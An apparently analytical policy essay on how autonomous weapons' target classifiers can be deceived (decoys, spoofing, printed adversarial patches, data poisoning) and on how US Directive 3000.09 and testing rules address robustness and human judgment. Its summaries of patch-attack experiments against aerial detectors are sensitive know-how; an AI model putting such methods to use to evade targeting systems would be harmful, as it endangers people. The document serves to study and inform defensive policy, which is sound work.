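# Vulnerability to deception as a reason for human control in military AI policy

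## How autonomous weapons can be deceived, and what a testable requirement would look like

An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. One long-standing example is the Harpy, a munition that can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours and dive into a radar when it finds one. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, Paul Scharre (2016) also counted more than 30 countries with air and missile defences that can fire by themselves while a person supervises.

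Governments, military alliances, humanitarian organisations and campaign groups disagree about whether to permit autonomous weapons and on what terms, but many of them hold that people must keep some part in decisions to use force. They usually argue from the law of armed conflict or from moral responsibility. A more practical argument is that the enemy has a strong incentive to make the weapon err and several ways of doing so. The strength of this argument depends on how well deception works outside a laboratory and on whether a person in the same position would do any better.

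### From a signal to a target

A camera, radar or radio receiver turns light or radio waves into data, and software searches the data for possible targets. Some designs do part of this work with a classifier, a machine-learning model that gives each object a label, such as "truck", and a score for how strongly the data match that label. The weapon can attack if the score passes the designers' threshold and the object is found within the area and period the operator set.

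In *Zebra Trucks*, an article by Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, described how an algorithm learns to recognise a truck. Developers give it a very large number of labelled images rather than a written description, and it learns to associate colours, textures and patterns with the labels. For a drone over Ukraine, forest-green paint and the letter Z, a symbol of the Russian invasion, would be obvious cues. Neither cue makes a vehicle a lawful target, and an opponent can change both by repainting the vehicle.

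An enemy can interfere at every stage between the scene and the decision, and also long before the weapon reaches the field.

| Interference | Where it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decoy | The scene | A dummy vehicle with the shape or heat of a real one |
| Evasion | The scene, and through it the model's input | A pattern on a vehicle that lowers the classifier's score |
| Spoofing | The sensor, receiver or model | False navigation signals that a receiver accepts as real |
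| Jamming | The receiver or the radio link | Noise that drowns out an operator's commands |
| Data poisoning | The training data | Wrongly labelled images in the training set |
| Hacking | The software and networks | Malware that enters during maintenance |

Evasion and data poisoning are adversarial attacks that try to make a machine-learning model err by manipulating its inputs or its training data, respectively. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines and classifies these attacks. It also lists privacy attacks, which extract information about a model or its data. When NIST published an earlier edition, SecurityWeek reported the institute's warning that no foolproof protection existed.

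A rule about cybersecurity may not cover evasion at all, because someone who paints a truck to deceive a weapon never touches the weapon, its network or its code. A hacker, by contrast, has to get into the software. Scharre recounts how two hackers did this with certain cars in 2015 and took control of the steering and brakes remotely. He also describes "behavioural hacking", in which an enemy who can predict how a system will react provokes that reaction without breaking in.

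### Printed patterns outside the laboratory

Much of the early research on evasion changed the pixels of image files. Printed attacks followed. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (Shrestha, Mahima and Perera, 2026) reviews several, including spectacle frames that attacked face recognition, printed marks on road signs and a patch that evaded a person detector. Results were already mixed for attacks seen from above, the view that matters for a drone. Du and colleagues put patches on and near real cars and reported that the attack worked, but Hartnett and colleagues found such attacks substantially harder than earlier work had implied.

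Two experiments from 2026 leave the evidence mixed. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) attacked YOLOv3, a widely used object detector, which they had trained to find cars from the air. They assumed the attacker had full knowledge of the model. A computer adjusted a coloured pattern step by step to lower the detector's confidence that a car was present, with penalties for colours that a printer cannot reproduce and for abrupt changes between neighbouring points. Woo and Lee printed the patterns on coated paper, in sheets about 1.2 by 0.8 metres for the roof and 3.2-metre strips for the ground around the car. They filmed three cars, in a side street from a height of about 40 metres and in a car park from a drone at about 60 metres, and collected 7,351 frames.

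In the street, the roof patches cut average confidence to between 20 and 34 per cent of the value for cars without a patch. In the car park, they cut it to between 21 and 75 per cent. The ground strips were less effective, cutting it to 43 per cent in one setting and 75 per cent in another. Simulation on image files had given the opposite ranking, with the strips reducing confidence by 86 per cent and the roof patch by 73 per cent. A developer who tested only on image files would therefore have prepared for the strips as the greater threat.

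These numbers need careful interpretation, partly because YOLOv3 dates from 2018. A lower confidence score also causes the detector to miss a car only if the score falls below the detection threshold. The outdoor test compares a car with a patch to a bare car, so it cannot separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the roof with paper. In Woo and Lee's simulation, a random, unoptimised roof patch reduced confidence by 29 per cent.

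Shrestha and colleagues made that comparison by scoring each attack against a control decal of the same size. In their simulated tests on detectors, between half and nine tenths of the apparent success came from the presence of an object on the vehicle. They then measured which colours their printer could produce, printed a decal within those limits, fixed it to two die-cast model vehicles and took 24 pairs of photographs, each pair with and without the decal. The attack failed in all 21 pairs where the scaled camera height fell within the range they had simulated, 19 to 63 metres. It succeeded once, at a distance below that range.

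The attack succeeded in none of the 21 attempts, but Shrestha and colleagues calculate that its true success rate could still be as high as 13.3 per cent. Their simulation had predicted 12.1 per cent, so the photographs cannot be used to distinguish a failed attack from one that works about one time in eight. The 13.3 per cent limit also understates the uncertainty, because the 21 pairs came from only seven independent poses. If the seven poses are counted as the trials, the same formula gives a limit of about 35 per cent. In simulation, success fell steeply with distance. Against one model, the decal succeeded in 69 per cent of cases at 19 to 30 metres and in 4 per cent at 50 to 63 metres.

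So a printed pattern can weaken an overhead detector when the attacker knows the model and the camera is close enough. How often it would defeat a fielded system is unknown, and neither experiment involved a weapon.

Russian forces have tried a cruder version in combat. In June 2026, photographs showed their supply trucks painted in bold black-and-white stripes, apparently to confuse the image recognition of Ukrainian strike drones. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin told RFE/RL that such paint makes a vehicle look unlike the images on which developers trained the classifier. De Cubber, more cautiously, expected an effect if the drone's database lacked such patterns. Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026) leaves open whether the paint works. It notes that the stripes make a truck more conspicuous to a human drone pilot and do nothing against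 a thermal sensor.

All of these attacks aim to hide a vehicle. If they succeed, the weapon misses a target it should have found, which is a military loss but harms no bystander. The case for human control rests mainly on the opposite error, an attack on the wrong object, which the physical evidence above does not address. Scharre cites an experiment in which image classifiers labelled pictures resembling static or wavy lines as animals and other objects with more than 99.6 per cent confidence, but it used image files rather than physical objects. Missed targets can lead indirectly to attacks on the wrong object, because a developer whose drones keep missing striped trucks will widen what counts as a truck, and the Ukrainian drones look for targets on roads that civilian traffic also uses. De Cubber warned that a model trained on military buses must not extend to school buses.

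### The argument for keeping a person

Scharre's report is an early full statement of the general argument. He set law and ethics aside, assumed that an autonomous weapon could lawfully do its job in at least some settings, and asked whether it would be safe.

1. An enemy can fool the weapon.
2. Copies of the weapon share the same software, so one deception can work against all of them.
3. A person would notice the error, or would at least limit the damage.
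4. Therefore a person must keep judgment over the use of force.

The first premise needs little defence, though the experiments show that "can" covers a wide range of probabilities. For the second, Scharre introduces damage potential, the harm that a failing system could do before someone corrects it. He compares weapons that might all carry the same radar-seeking sensor. A HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked, so a faulty sensor can do only limited harm, and the crew can decline to fire the next one. A Harpy has hours to find a wrong target, but it can hit only one. A reusable drone that needed no approval could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition, and a fleet of such drones could do so at the same time. Scharre grants that people also err, but thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake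 in the same way.

That contrast is somewhat too favourable to people. Soldiers share training, doctrine and equipment, and Scharre's own main case shows a shared human error. On 24 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air defence battery misidentified a British Tornado aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. The system was in a mode that required human approval, and the operator accepted the identification and authorised the shot, which killed the crew. An internal Army investigation criticised the whole Patriot community for "trusting the system without question", which researchers call automation bias.

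The third premise is therefore an empirical claim that can be false. The Patriot case counts against its first half, since the person did not notice. Scharre uses the same case to support its second half, because operators soon realised that something was wrong and stopped the system, whereas a Patriot that nobody could halt might have shot down many more aircraft. No enemy had deceived the battery, so the case is evidence about people who supervise machines and only indirectly about deception.

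Other cases favour the human. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and correctly reported a malfunction. In 1999 the crew of an American F-15E was guiding a weapon towards a suspected radar in Serbia. Twelve seconds before impact, they saw what looked like a church steeple and steered the weapon into an empty field. Humphreys also says that a person who looks at a striped truck sees a truck.

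These cases differ mostly in what information the person had. Petrov could compare the alarm with his knowledge of strategy, and the F-15E crew had a picture of the target. In a second Patriot accident, on 2 April 2003, the operators responded to a false missile track, probably caused by electromagnetic interference, and had no way of knowing it was false. If the operator's only information is the output of the deceived system, the deception reaches the operator too. The operator also needs enough time. Scharre gives the example of chess played by teams of people and computers, where the human partner adds nothing once a move must be made within 30 to 60 seconds.

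Even if all three premises hold, human control is only one of several policies they could support. They could also justify harder testing before anyone fields the weapon, or narrower use, such as only at sea, only against radars or only for a few minutes. Another option is a ban. The Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* calls for one, while accepting that the danger of rapid fratricide (attacks on one's own side) gives militaries a reason to keep people as a fail-safe. Scharre asked militaries to weigh the risk against the military value and preferred teams of people and machines wherever possible, but he did not demand a person in every decision.

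### Five questions for a requirement

Each of these conclusions depends on being able to tell whether a weapon resists deception well enough. This quality is usually called robustness, meaning how well a system keeps performing when conditions change or an opponent interferes. Requiring systems to be "robust" does not by itself exclude any weapon. A testable requirement, one that a weapon could fail, has to answer five questions.

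1. Which interference? Painted patterns, false navigation signals and poisoned training data call for different defences and different tests.
2. Which measure? Candidates include the share of targets missed, the loss of confidence and the share of engagements that hit something the operator did not intend. US policy calls the last of these an unintended engagement.
3. What level? The rule needs a number or some other line, such as no more than 1 wrong engagement in 100 trials.
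4. Which test? The answer covers the number of trials, the conditions, the sensors and how much the mock attacker knows about the model.
5. Who checks, and what follows a failure? A developer who grades its own weapon and may field it anyway is under no real constraint.

A policy document can reasonably leave some of the answers to a technical standard or a contract, but then the requirement doesn't exist until somebody writes that standard or contract.

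The third and fourth questions hang together, and the link is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a rule says that wrong engagements may occur in at most 1 trial in 100 under a stated kind of deception, and that the developer must show this with 95 per cent confidence. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* independent trials pass without any error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The developer needs enough trials to make a clean run improbable for a weapon that is worse than the limit. With *p* at 0.01, the chance must fall to 0.05 or less:

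0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That gives 299 trials without an error. The same calculation gives 2,995 trials for a limit of 1 in 1,000 and 29,956 for 1 in 10,000. Shrestha and colleagues' 13.3 per cent ceiling comes from the same formula, solved for the limit with 21 trials.

If the weapon makes one wrong engagement during the test, the developer needs 473 trials instead of 299 to support the same claim. Even a weapon with a true error rate of 1 in 1,000, ten times better than the limit of 1 in 100, would make at least one error in about a quarter of 299-trial tests. Whoever writes the rule has to decide beforehand whether a developer may extend the test after an error, because a developer who can keep repeating the test will eventually get a run without errors.

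Even a low error rate can cause many fratricides if a system encounters friendly forces often enough. Scharre observes that a policymaker might consider a 1 in 10,000 chance of fratricide fairly safe. But Patriot batteries had the opportunity to observe friendly aircraft millions of times in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that rate would have meant hundreds of fratricides.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations in which the weapon will operate. Consecutive video frames are not independent, so Woo and Lee's 7,351 frames of three cars amount to far fewer than 7,351 trials. The resemblance is harder to achieve, because an opponent chooses the deceptions that a weapon will encounter in war and will prefer whatever the testers left out. If a developer runs 299 trials against zebra stripes without a failure, the result supports a claim only about zebra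 stripes, on the sensor and model version tested. It gives no figure for swirls, decoys or false radar returns, and more trials with stripes would not supply one.

The trucks in Ukraine show how quickly a result can become outdated. Soon after the first stripes appeared, RFE/RL described a Russian truck with a swirling pattern. Humphreys expects developers to retrain the classifier on thousands of images of painted vehicles, the other side to change the paint, and the cycle to repeat. Retraining also produces a new model, so the old model's clean trials no longer count as evidence for the new one.

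Testers can imitate the opponent. The rule can require a team to search for new patterns, rather than test a fixed list, with a specified budget, number of weeks and level of access to the model. Woo and Lee assumed full knowledge, the most severe case, to find the upper bound of the detector's vulnerability to printed patches. If the team finds nothing, the result describes what attackers with those means could achieve in that time. It does not establish how likely a better-equipped enemy is to succeed later, so the rule must also specify when the search is to be repeated.

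## US Directive 3000.09 and enemy countermeasures

Directive 3000.09 is the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. When the department issued it on 21 November 2012, no other country had published such a detailed policy, according to Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The department reissued the directive in 2017 without substantive changes and revised it on 25 January 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to the armed services, the combatant commands and the defence agencies, but not to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

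The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Secretary of War (the administration's title for the Secretary of Defense) 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews. News coverage up to 2 December 2026 gives no sign of a new text. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), published that day, covers a different document, a timetable for a new headquarters for drones and robotic weapons. The department may have updated the directive without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April, but on the public record the 2023 text is still in force.

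The memorandum gives some idea of what an update would favour. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a shift in priority from governance to speed of adoption. The White House blames "undue bureaucracy" for slow adoption, but also requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance under a variety of circumstances", including unintended ones, but does not specify the level. Agencies must also ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or secretly modify an AI system that troops depend on. Contractual clauses can bind suppliers, but they cannot prevent an enemy from deceiving a system by repainting a truck.

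The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force. The nearest equivalents in it are the chain of command, commanders' accountability and "controllability", meaning the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action.

### What counts as a failure

The directive's stated purpose includes reducing failures that could lead to unintended engagements, so its reach depends on the glossary's definition of a failure, which is any actual or perceived loss of intended function. The listed causes include jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyber-attacks, supply chain infiltration and "other enemy countermeasures or actions", as well as coding errors, malfunctions, human error and poor interaction between people and machines. Human Rights Watch traces this list back to 2012.

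The department thus treats a deceived weapon as a kind of failure, like a broken one, so every duty to minimise failures also covers deception. It also lists the operator as a possible cause of failure. It does not list evasion separately, so evasion falls under "other enemy countermeasures". Data poisoning fits under infiltration of the supply chain if the enemy corrupts a contractor's data, but it fits less well if the contractor collects images that an enemy has planted online.

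The 2023 revision added an explanation of what "minimizing" failure means. Developers must reduce the probability and consequences of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while the weapon still meets its mission objectives. They do not have to reach the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Some clause of this kind is unavoidable, because any weapon that fires could hit the wrong object.

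In a hypothetical case, a drone searches a road that carries 100 enemy trucks and 900 civilian vehicles. It attacks 60 trucks and 1 civilian vehicle with a strict confidence threshold, or 90 trucks and 9 civilian vehicles with a looser one. Under the clause, the department could accept either setting, or neither, depending on the mission and on how much harm it will tolerate within the law of war. If the enemy then paints stripes on its trucks, the strict setting finds only 20 of them. The department now has more reason to choose the looser setting to meet its mission objectives, although the civilian vehicles have not changed. A countermeasure that only hides trucks can therefore raise the level of harm that officials are willing to call acceptable.

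The clause also applies only to unintended engagements. A drone that overlooks a striped truck has not performed as intended, so it has failed under the glossary's definition. However, the duty to minimise failure covers that miss only through the words about mission objectives.

Human Rights Watch objects that never engaging a target may be the right result for a weapon that targets people or operates without meaningful human control. This is an argument for banning such weapons, but the clause covers weapons the department has decided to permit. For those weapons, the more serious defect is that the definition specifies neither a figure nor who should set one. Elsewhere, the directive has the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds.

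The meaning of "unintended engagement" also changed in 2023. The 2012 definition covered force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that the operators had not meant to target, and the new one covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch fears that the new definition excludes indirect harm, such as civilian suffering caused by a strike on infrastructure. A Pentagon official told civil society groups at a January 2023 briefing that the department had wanted to broaden the term. The definition also includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Human Rights Watch does not quote that part, and the gap is probably smaller than its example suggests. A weapon that attacks a bus because a false signal marked it as a truck has caused an unintended engagement under both versions.

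### The duties to withstand an enemy

Paragraph 1.2.a sets the general requirement that verification and testing provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The requirement applies to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected.

The word "adaptive" means that testing against last year's decoys alone is not enough. The phrase "realistic and practicable" limits which countermeasures the tests must cover. Striped paint certainly qualifies, since it is cheap and Russian crews have used it. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a pattern that an attacker can design only with full access to the model, as in Woo and Lee's experiment. The answer may depend on whether the enemy has captured one of the drones. The directive's paragraph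 does not assign anyone to decide which countermeasures qualify.

Paragraph 2.9.b(4) deals with AI specifically and is the only place in the directive where the term "adversarial attacks" appears. The heads of the armed services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must design systems with "robust AI", so that the systems are resilient "in real-world settings and against adversarial attacks and spoofing". The glossary refers readers to the Department of Defense's Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway for the meaning of "robust AI". Testers must then verify that the AI is robust "according to design requirements", so a service that writes modest requirements has less to prove.

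Evidence from October 2026 suggests that military AI projects do not always follow the responsible AI policy on which the directive relies. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten military AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets, a set of guidelines from 2021. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and the ten included surveillance and decision aids as well as systems that identify targets, so the survey cannot show that any weapon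 breached the directive. But a duty defined by responsible AI policy is weak if the people who write requirements have not absorbed that policy.

The directive also applies the department's five AI ethical principles (Responsible, Equitable, Traceable, Reliable and Governable), which the Secretary of Defense adopted on 21 February 2020. Reliable and Governable are the most relevant to deception.

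Under "Reliable", AI must have "explicit, well-defined uses", and the department must test its safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout its life. Defined uses make testing feasible, because nobody can test a classifier against everything. But an enemy will try to create conditions outside those uses. If the defined use is to find military trucks in ordinary paint, good test results are little evidence that the classifier can find trucks painted with zebra stripes. The White House's definition of robustness is wider, since it also covers conditions outside the intended ones.

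"Governable" AI must be able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and it must be possible to disengage or deactivate a system that "demonstrate[s] unintended behavior". The principle does not specify whether a person or an automatic mechanism does this. Either would have to recognise the behaviour as unintended, which is difficult when a weapon has misidentified a decoy as a tank, because all its own indicators show it working as designed.

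Human Rights Watch found some of the older wording on robustness stronger. The 2012 procedures were to "ensure" that systems were robust enough, while the revised policy paragraph requires "sufficient confidence", a phrase that appears six times in the new text and never in the old. The new phrase describes testing more accurately, because no number of trials can ensure that an error will not occur. The 299 error-free trials calculated earlier support a limit of 1 error in 100 only at 95 per cent confidence. But "sufficient", unlike "95 per cent", cannot be checked. The department has not dropped the stronger wording altogether, since "ensure" still appears in one place, at the head of the directive's section on testing.

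The 2012 robustness clause also named the danger of "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". The department deleted these words in 2023. The official at the briefing explained that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from "judgment". Several other paragraphs still require weapons to resist interference by unauthorised parties.

### Human judgment beside robustness

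The directive's best-known sentence, which opens paragraph 1.2.a, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The sub-paragraphs that follow set out duties on testing, robustness, cybersecurity and operator controls.

This arrangement suggests that weapons must be robust so that human judgment can be effective. A commander who launches a weapon decides about the use of force only if the weapon then does roughly what the commander expected. If an enemy can redirect it with a false signal, the enemy makes part of that decision. This reasoning is sensible, but it reverses Scharre's argument, which moves from the weapon's weakness to the need for a person. It is also a reconstruction, because the directive doesn't state how the two duties are related and nowhere bases the requirement for human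 judgment on vulnerability to deception.

On paper, the directive requires both human judgment and resistance to enemy tricks, and meeting one requirement does not relax the other. Even a weapon that resisted every known trick would still have to leave room for human judgment.

The directive permits autonomous weapons, and its requirement for "human judgment" can be met without a person approving each attack. The officials who review a design look for that judgment in the "planning and employment processes", so a commander may exercise it entirely before launch, by choosing the area, the period and the type of target. If the enemy sets out decoys after launch, even a careful commander will not have seen them when making those choices.

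Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other constraints to end the engagement or obtain more input from the operator. This safeguard depends on the weapon detecting that it has left its limits. False navigation signals can make it calculate that it is still inside the permitted area, so leaving that area would not trigger the requirement.

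The other provision defines an operator-supervised weapon as one that must let operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", including after a system failure. Failures include those caused by spoofing and decoys, so together the two definitions make the supervisor a safeguard against deception. This is the closest the directive comes to Scharre's third premise, that a person would notice the error or at least limit the damage. It contains no evidence for that premise, but it does require readable displays, feedback on the system's status and training that covers possible enemy actions. These measures help an operator who has some independent view of the target, which the crew in the second Patriot accident of 2003 lacked.

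Human Rights Watch criticises the central phrase because neither version of the directive explains what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. The organisation prefers the word "control", which covers both the mental decision and the physical act that prevents harm. If the enemy deceives a weapon that nobody can call back, a commander who planned the attack with care has still exercised judgment but has lost control in the ordinary sense of the word.

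The department's official said that removing "control" from the robustness clause was "cleaner" and kept attention on human judgment. The range of weapons that the directive covers illustrates the case for a flexible standard. A ship's defences may have seconds to stop a salvo of missiles, while a loitering munition may search for hours. If every engagement needed a person's approval, some missiles would get through, but a rule loose enough for missile defence would give the loitering munition far too much freedom. The word "appropriate" lets officials set a different level of human judgment for each weapon, and the directive also has the Under Secretary for Policy revisit the guidance as technology and military needs change. However, an outsider can't tell whether a given weapon meets the standard, because there is no defined level for that weapon until officials choose one.

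### The senior reviews

Officials make that choice in two reviews, which new autonomous weapons must pass unless they are exempt. The first is before formal development, which follows the preliminary design review, and the second is before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering joins them for the first review, and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment joins them for the second. All three officials in each review must approve.

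| Subject | What officials verify before development | What officials verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design includes the capabilities that people need to exercise it | Controls, doctrine and training have proved adequate for it |
| Enemy action | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action | Tests assess performance under such conditions |
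| Tampering and hacking | The design addresses and minimises failures | Protections are in place, and a monitoring regime watches for changes in environment, data and use |
| Correction of errors | No separate item | Tests have demonstrated that developers can reprogram the system quickly enough |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

Before a system is fielded, the directive requires tests to "have demonstrated" that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. For enemy action, the tests need only "assess" the system's performance. Officials could refuse approval after a poor assessment, but the directive does not specify what result would require them to.

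Rapid reprogramming is useful in a contest like the one over painted trucks in Ukraine, but it also raises the question of when a retrained weapon counts as a new one. The directive requires a modified version to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Human Rights Watch lists this rule among the 2023 revisions and accepts that it could address an old complaint that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military had first deployed them unarmed, for surveillance.

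Unusually, the rule makes the enemy's behaviour a reason to reopen an approval, but it applies only to modified versions of a weapon. Suppose the enemy starts painting stripes on its trucks a month after the department has fielded a drone. If nobody alters the drone, it keeps its approval despite the new countermeasure, though the service that owns it has a separate duty to monitor whether changes in its environment call for further testing. If the developer retrains the classifier on striped trucks, the drone becomes a modified version, and someone has to decide whether the difference is substantial. The developer has good reason to argue that the difference is small, because the enemy could change the paint again during a full review.

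Four kinds of weapon skip the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend installations or crewed vehicles and vessels against sudden or massed attacks, and engage only materiel (equipment rather than people);
- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel.

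The general duties in paragraph 1.2.a still apply to semi-autonomous and operator-supervised weapons, which go through the ordinary acquisition process, but the exemptions remove review by senior officials for some weapons that an enemy can readily deceive. The semi-autonomous category includes homing missiles that lock on to a target after launch. These missiles depend on tactics that make it likely that only the intended targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on, and a well-placed decoy defeats those tactics. The exemptions for defensive systems rely on the supervising operator and on the targets being equipment. Both Patriot accidents of 2003 involved a supervised defensive system of this general kind.

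The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior reviews in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the duties in paragraph 1.2.a, so in principle even a weapon fielded in a hurry must first undergo realistic tests. Urgent need is most likely in wartime, when the enemy's countermeasures also change fastest.

Little is publicly known about how the reviews work in practice. In 2019 a department spokesperson said no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. At the January 2023 briefing, the official was asked about reviews under the 2012 directive but would not comment on individual systems. Human Rights Watch asked the department to make the process transparent and to limit the use of waivers. Without published results, nobody outside the department can tell whether officials have ever stopped a weapon because an enemy could deceive it.

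### The directive and the five questions

The directive addresses the question about interference better than the others. It names decoys, spoofing, jamming, cyber-attacks and adversarial attacks, though only as broad categories. It also gives a reasonably clear measure, the probability and consequences of unintended engagements.

Directive 3000.09 uses the terms "acceptable", "sufficient" and "appropriate" without defining them by a figure or other threshold. The Department of Defense requires tests to include realistic conditions and possible enemy action, but it does not specify the number of trials or what the mock attacker knows, and it leaves the standards to its testing officials.

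For weapons that need senior review, the directive makes clear who checks them and what follows. Its flow chart ends with an instruction not to develop or field a weapon that lacks approval. Many policies on military AI have no comparable sanction. But refusal depends on the judgment of three officials rather than on a result the developer knew in advance it had to reach. Although a weapon can fail the review, it cannot fail the robustness requirement as written, because the directive sets no threshold for failure.

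### From starting the action to monitoring it

The department's targeting doctrine suggests that what counts as "appropriate levels" of human judgment could change considerably while the phrase stays the same. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg report, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine in April 2026 but did not release it. A new chapter on the future describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating actions, and predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

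However, the doctrine also warns against over-reliance on AI output "without human oversight", and an appendix says that automation does not replace human thinking. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's statement is compatible with the chapter because it describes the present, while the chapter concerns the future.

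The future system would also be compatible with the directive, which already allows operator-supervised weapons and, after senior review, weapons without a supervisor. But the person would monitor attacks instead of initiating them, and so would have to find a reason to stop rather than a reason to strike, usually in less time and often from the same data that misled the machine. Even the Patriot operator who had to approve the shot in March 2003 did not question the machine, and a monitor would be under less pressure to question it.

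The doctrine mentions that AI may quickly compare data on a target from several platforms to check whether the information is true, which could help against deception. For example, a decoy with the right shape but no heat would fool a camera but not a thermal sensor. The comparison does not help if the enemy has deceived both sensors, a case that NDTV's quotations from the doctrine do not discuss.

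Congress may write parts of the directive into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee completed in June. The bill would make the directive's standard of human judgment and its review process law, and would repeat its language on adaptive adversaries. It would also specify that human judgment requires supervision by operators, a way to intervene or terminate, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data and records of how the system selected its targets. A repository would collect failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which could eventually provide the evidence on deception that the secret reviews do not.

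These provisions tie human control to failure more closely than the directive does, because a fail-safe is meant for when the machine goes wrong. But they do not specify how robust a system must be. The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the same technologies. In the autumn of 2026, National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* still treated the final act as yet to come.

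## Whether US testing rules make the directive measurable

Directive 3000.09 contains no numbers, but it requires several officials to produce standards that could include them. The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering oversees standards and metrics for developmental testing, which engineers do while they can still change a design. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees standards for operational testing, which shows how a finished system performs in realistic conditions. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) issues guidance on testing AI.

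The exact wording weakens some of these duties. The phrase "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" comes from paragraph 2.3.b, which has the Under Secretary oversee research and development "priorities" for autonomy in weapons. It lists the thresholds among these priorities, along with new test methods. An official could arguably comply by funding research into what the thresholds should be. The paragraph sets no deadline and does not make a weapon's approval depend on meeting a threshold.

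The directive applies the phrase "concrete, testable requirements" to two different things. Paragraph 2.3.c covers "all non-AI elements" of a weapon. For AI, paragraphs 2.3.d and 2.8.b have the Under Secretary and the CDAO write testable requirements for implementing the department's ethical principles and its Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. An enemy can spoof a drone's ordinary satellite receiver or use paint to evade its classifier. Under these rules, the receiver comes under a plain engineering duty, but for the classifier, officials first have to turn a principle such as "Reliable" into something a tester can measure.

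The directive also refers readers to the June 2022 Pathway for the meaning of "robust AI". The department's later test manual cites the Pathway too, but the manual's own glossary of nearly 40 terms does not include "robust" or "robustness". The closest term is "reliable", which covers AI that gives consistent and accurate outputs, withstands errors and recovers quickly from interruptions. A deceived classifier may still be consistent, for example by labelling every decoy a tank. Even a definition of "robust" would not set the level required, which the directive leaves to each weapon's design requirements.

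| Duty in the directive | Who has it | What the test manual adds |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum thresholds of risk and reliability | Research and Engineering | No figure |
| Testable requirements for non-AI elements | Research and Engineering | References to separate rules on software and survivability |
| Testable requirements for the ethical principles | Research and Engineering, with the CDAO | An order to evaluate the principles, with the CDAO's toolkit for the specifics |
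| Standards for operational tests | Operational Test and Evaluation | Rules on data, attacks, operators and monitoring |
| Proof that AI is robust "according to design requirements" | The service or agency that develops the weapon | Metrics that each programme tailors to its own system |

### What testers must attack

The test director approved the Department of Defense manual *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* on 9 December 2024, partly under the authority of Directive 3000.09. The manual covers AI-enabled and autonomous systems on every acquisition route, including secret programmes. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, as truck-detecting classifiers do. It excludes reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. On that wording, the manual would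 cover a drone's classifier but not manoeuvres the drone learned by trial and error.

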